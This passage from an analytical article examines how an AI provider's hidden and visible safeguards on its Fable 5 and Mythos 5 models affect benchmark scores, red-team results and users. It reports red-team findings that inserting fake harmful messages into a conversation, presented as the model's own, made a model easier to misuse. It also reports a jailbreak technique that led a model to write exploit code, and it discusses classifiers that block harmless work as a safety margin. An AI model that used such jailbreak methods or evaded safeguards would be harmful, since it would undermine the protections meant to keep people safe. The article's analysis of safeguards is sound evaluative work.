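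Hidden changes can spoil measurements as well. Anthropic's published Terminal-Bench scores were 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Because Anthropic recorded the fallbacks, a reader can estimate what Fable should have scored if the tasks that fell back were no harder than the rest, and Opus did as well on them as it usually does:

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9

The actual score is 2.6 points lower. The flagged tasks may have been harder, Opus may have struggled to take over half-finished work, or the difference may be due to chance. Nobody outside Anthropic could do this calculation for a hidden safeguard. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the testing company Artificial Analysis labelled its leading score as Fable "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8", so readers know that two models contributed to it.

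A safeguard that affects 0.03% of traffic would barely change most test scores. It would matter most in a study of how much AI speeds up AI research, which would underestimate the speedup because the safeguard targets that ability. A provider could give selected researchers an unrestricted model, but everyone else would have to trust their results.

Quietly sending a request to Opus would be less deceptive than weakening Fable, because the user would at least get an honest attempt from another model. But it would still mislead anyone testing Fable or paying for its abilities.

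A provider can get most of the benefit of secrecy by keeping the classifier's training examples and threshold private, while still showing a notice each time it intervenes. For misuse that it can tolerate briefly, it can run a hidden review that leaves the answer unchanged, like Anthropic's self-assessment. An attacker still learns something from a notice, so a visible safeguard has to cover a somewhat wider range of requests. This causes extra false positives, but users can see them, work around them and report them.

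### Faults hidden by a filter

A filter can make a model look safer than it is, even if everyone knows the filter is there. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without the filter in about 2,900 simulated investigations, in which another model tried to draw out bad behaviour. Overall, Mythos 5 was about as easy to misuse as Opus 4.8, but it was easier to push into bad behaviour by inserting fake harmful messages into the conversation as though it had written them.

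In a smaller set of about 440 investigations, Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers and fallback in place, and Fable now appeared harder to misuse than Opus 4.8. But in more than half of the conversations, at least one request fell back to Opus, so the result partly reflects Opus's behaviour. A tester with access only to Fable could easily have missed the weakness in the underlying model.

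The model's behaviour without filters also matters, even if the public only uses the filtered system. The same weights run with fewer filters for Mythos customers, and filters sometimes fail to run, as on Anthropic's feedback platforms. A fault may also appear in an area that no classifier covers.

A system prompt can hide a model's faults in the same way. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic largely solved this on its chat site by changing the system prompt, and planned to correct the fault when training later models. Until then, developers who used either model with a different system prompt might still encounter it.

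The best protection is to test the model with and without its filters and publish both sets of results, as Anthropic did in part. Developers can also use each block to decide what to address in the next round of training. Outside testers can do neither if the intervention is hidden from them.

### How fast a classifier can change

Anthropic revised Fable's safeguards several times in its first three months.

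| 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June | Made the hidden safeguard visible | More false positives expected |
| July | Trained a new cybersecurity classifier | Blocks one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases |
| August | Rewrote the biology rules and retrained the classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Narrowed the cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session |

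The July change followed a June 12 export-control order in which the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order came after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic still trained a classifier to block the technique, which it announced on June 30. Retraining Fable instead would have meant repeating a broad range of tests on the new weights.

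The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles new techniques. The update also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic didn't publish by how much. The company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to leave what it calls a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak that unlocks only requests in the margin does little damage, but the margin also blocks people doing ordinary work.

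The August update took several weeks. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted requests, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable could then answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology blocked, which left a lot of room for improvement. The 85% figure also doesn't show how much of the gain came from a more accurate classifier and how much from more permissive rules. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests, but didn't publish a miss rate.

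The same uncertainty applies to September's 60% reduction. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes it partly to a policy change that lets people use the model to find software flaws, but not to write code that exploits them.

These examples suggest that a company can change what happens to a flagged request within days if the fallback already exists, and can retrain a classifier in two or three weeks to meet an urgent threat. Other companies may be slower, since Anthropic had doubled the staff working on these cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. Updates also take time to reach every customer. The August classifier went to Anthropic's own services first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's to follow.

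Complaints gave Anthropic a commercial reason to hurry. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Users could complain about the fallbacks because they could see them.

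### The rules under Fable 5.2

With Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic still shows users a notice when another model takes over, and a label on the answer identifies the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Opus 4.8 takes over requests about offensive hacking, and the newer Opus 5 takes over those about biology, chemistry and frontier AI development. Requests to extract the model's reasoning are not passed to another model.

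False positives are still common in some fields. Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates even for routine security work, and advises against using Fable for professional biology research. The classifiers also scan files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. After a fallback, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back.

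Anthropic still makes one invisible change to Claude's answers. To comply with European rules, it watermarks the output of models released after August 2, 2026 with a hidden statistical sign that Claude helped write the text. Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on quality and contains no information about the user. Unlike the safeguard Anthropic abandoned in June, the watermark doesn't depend on what the user asks and isn't meant to make the answer worse.
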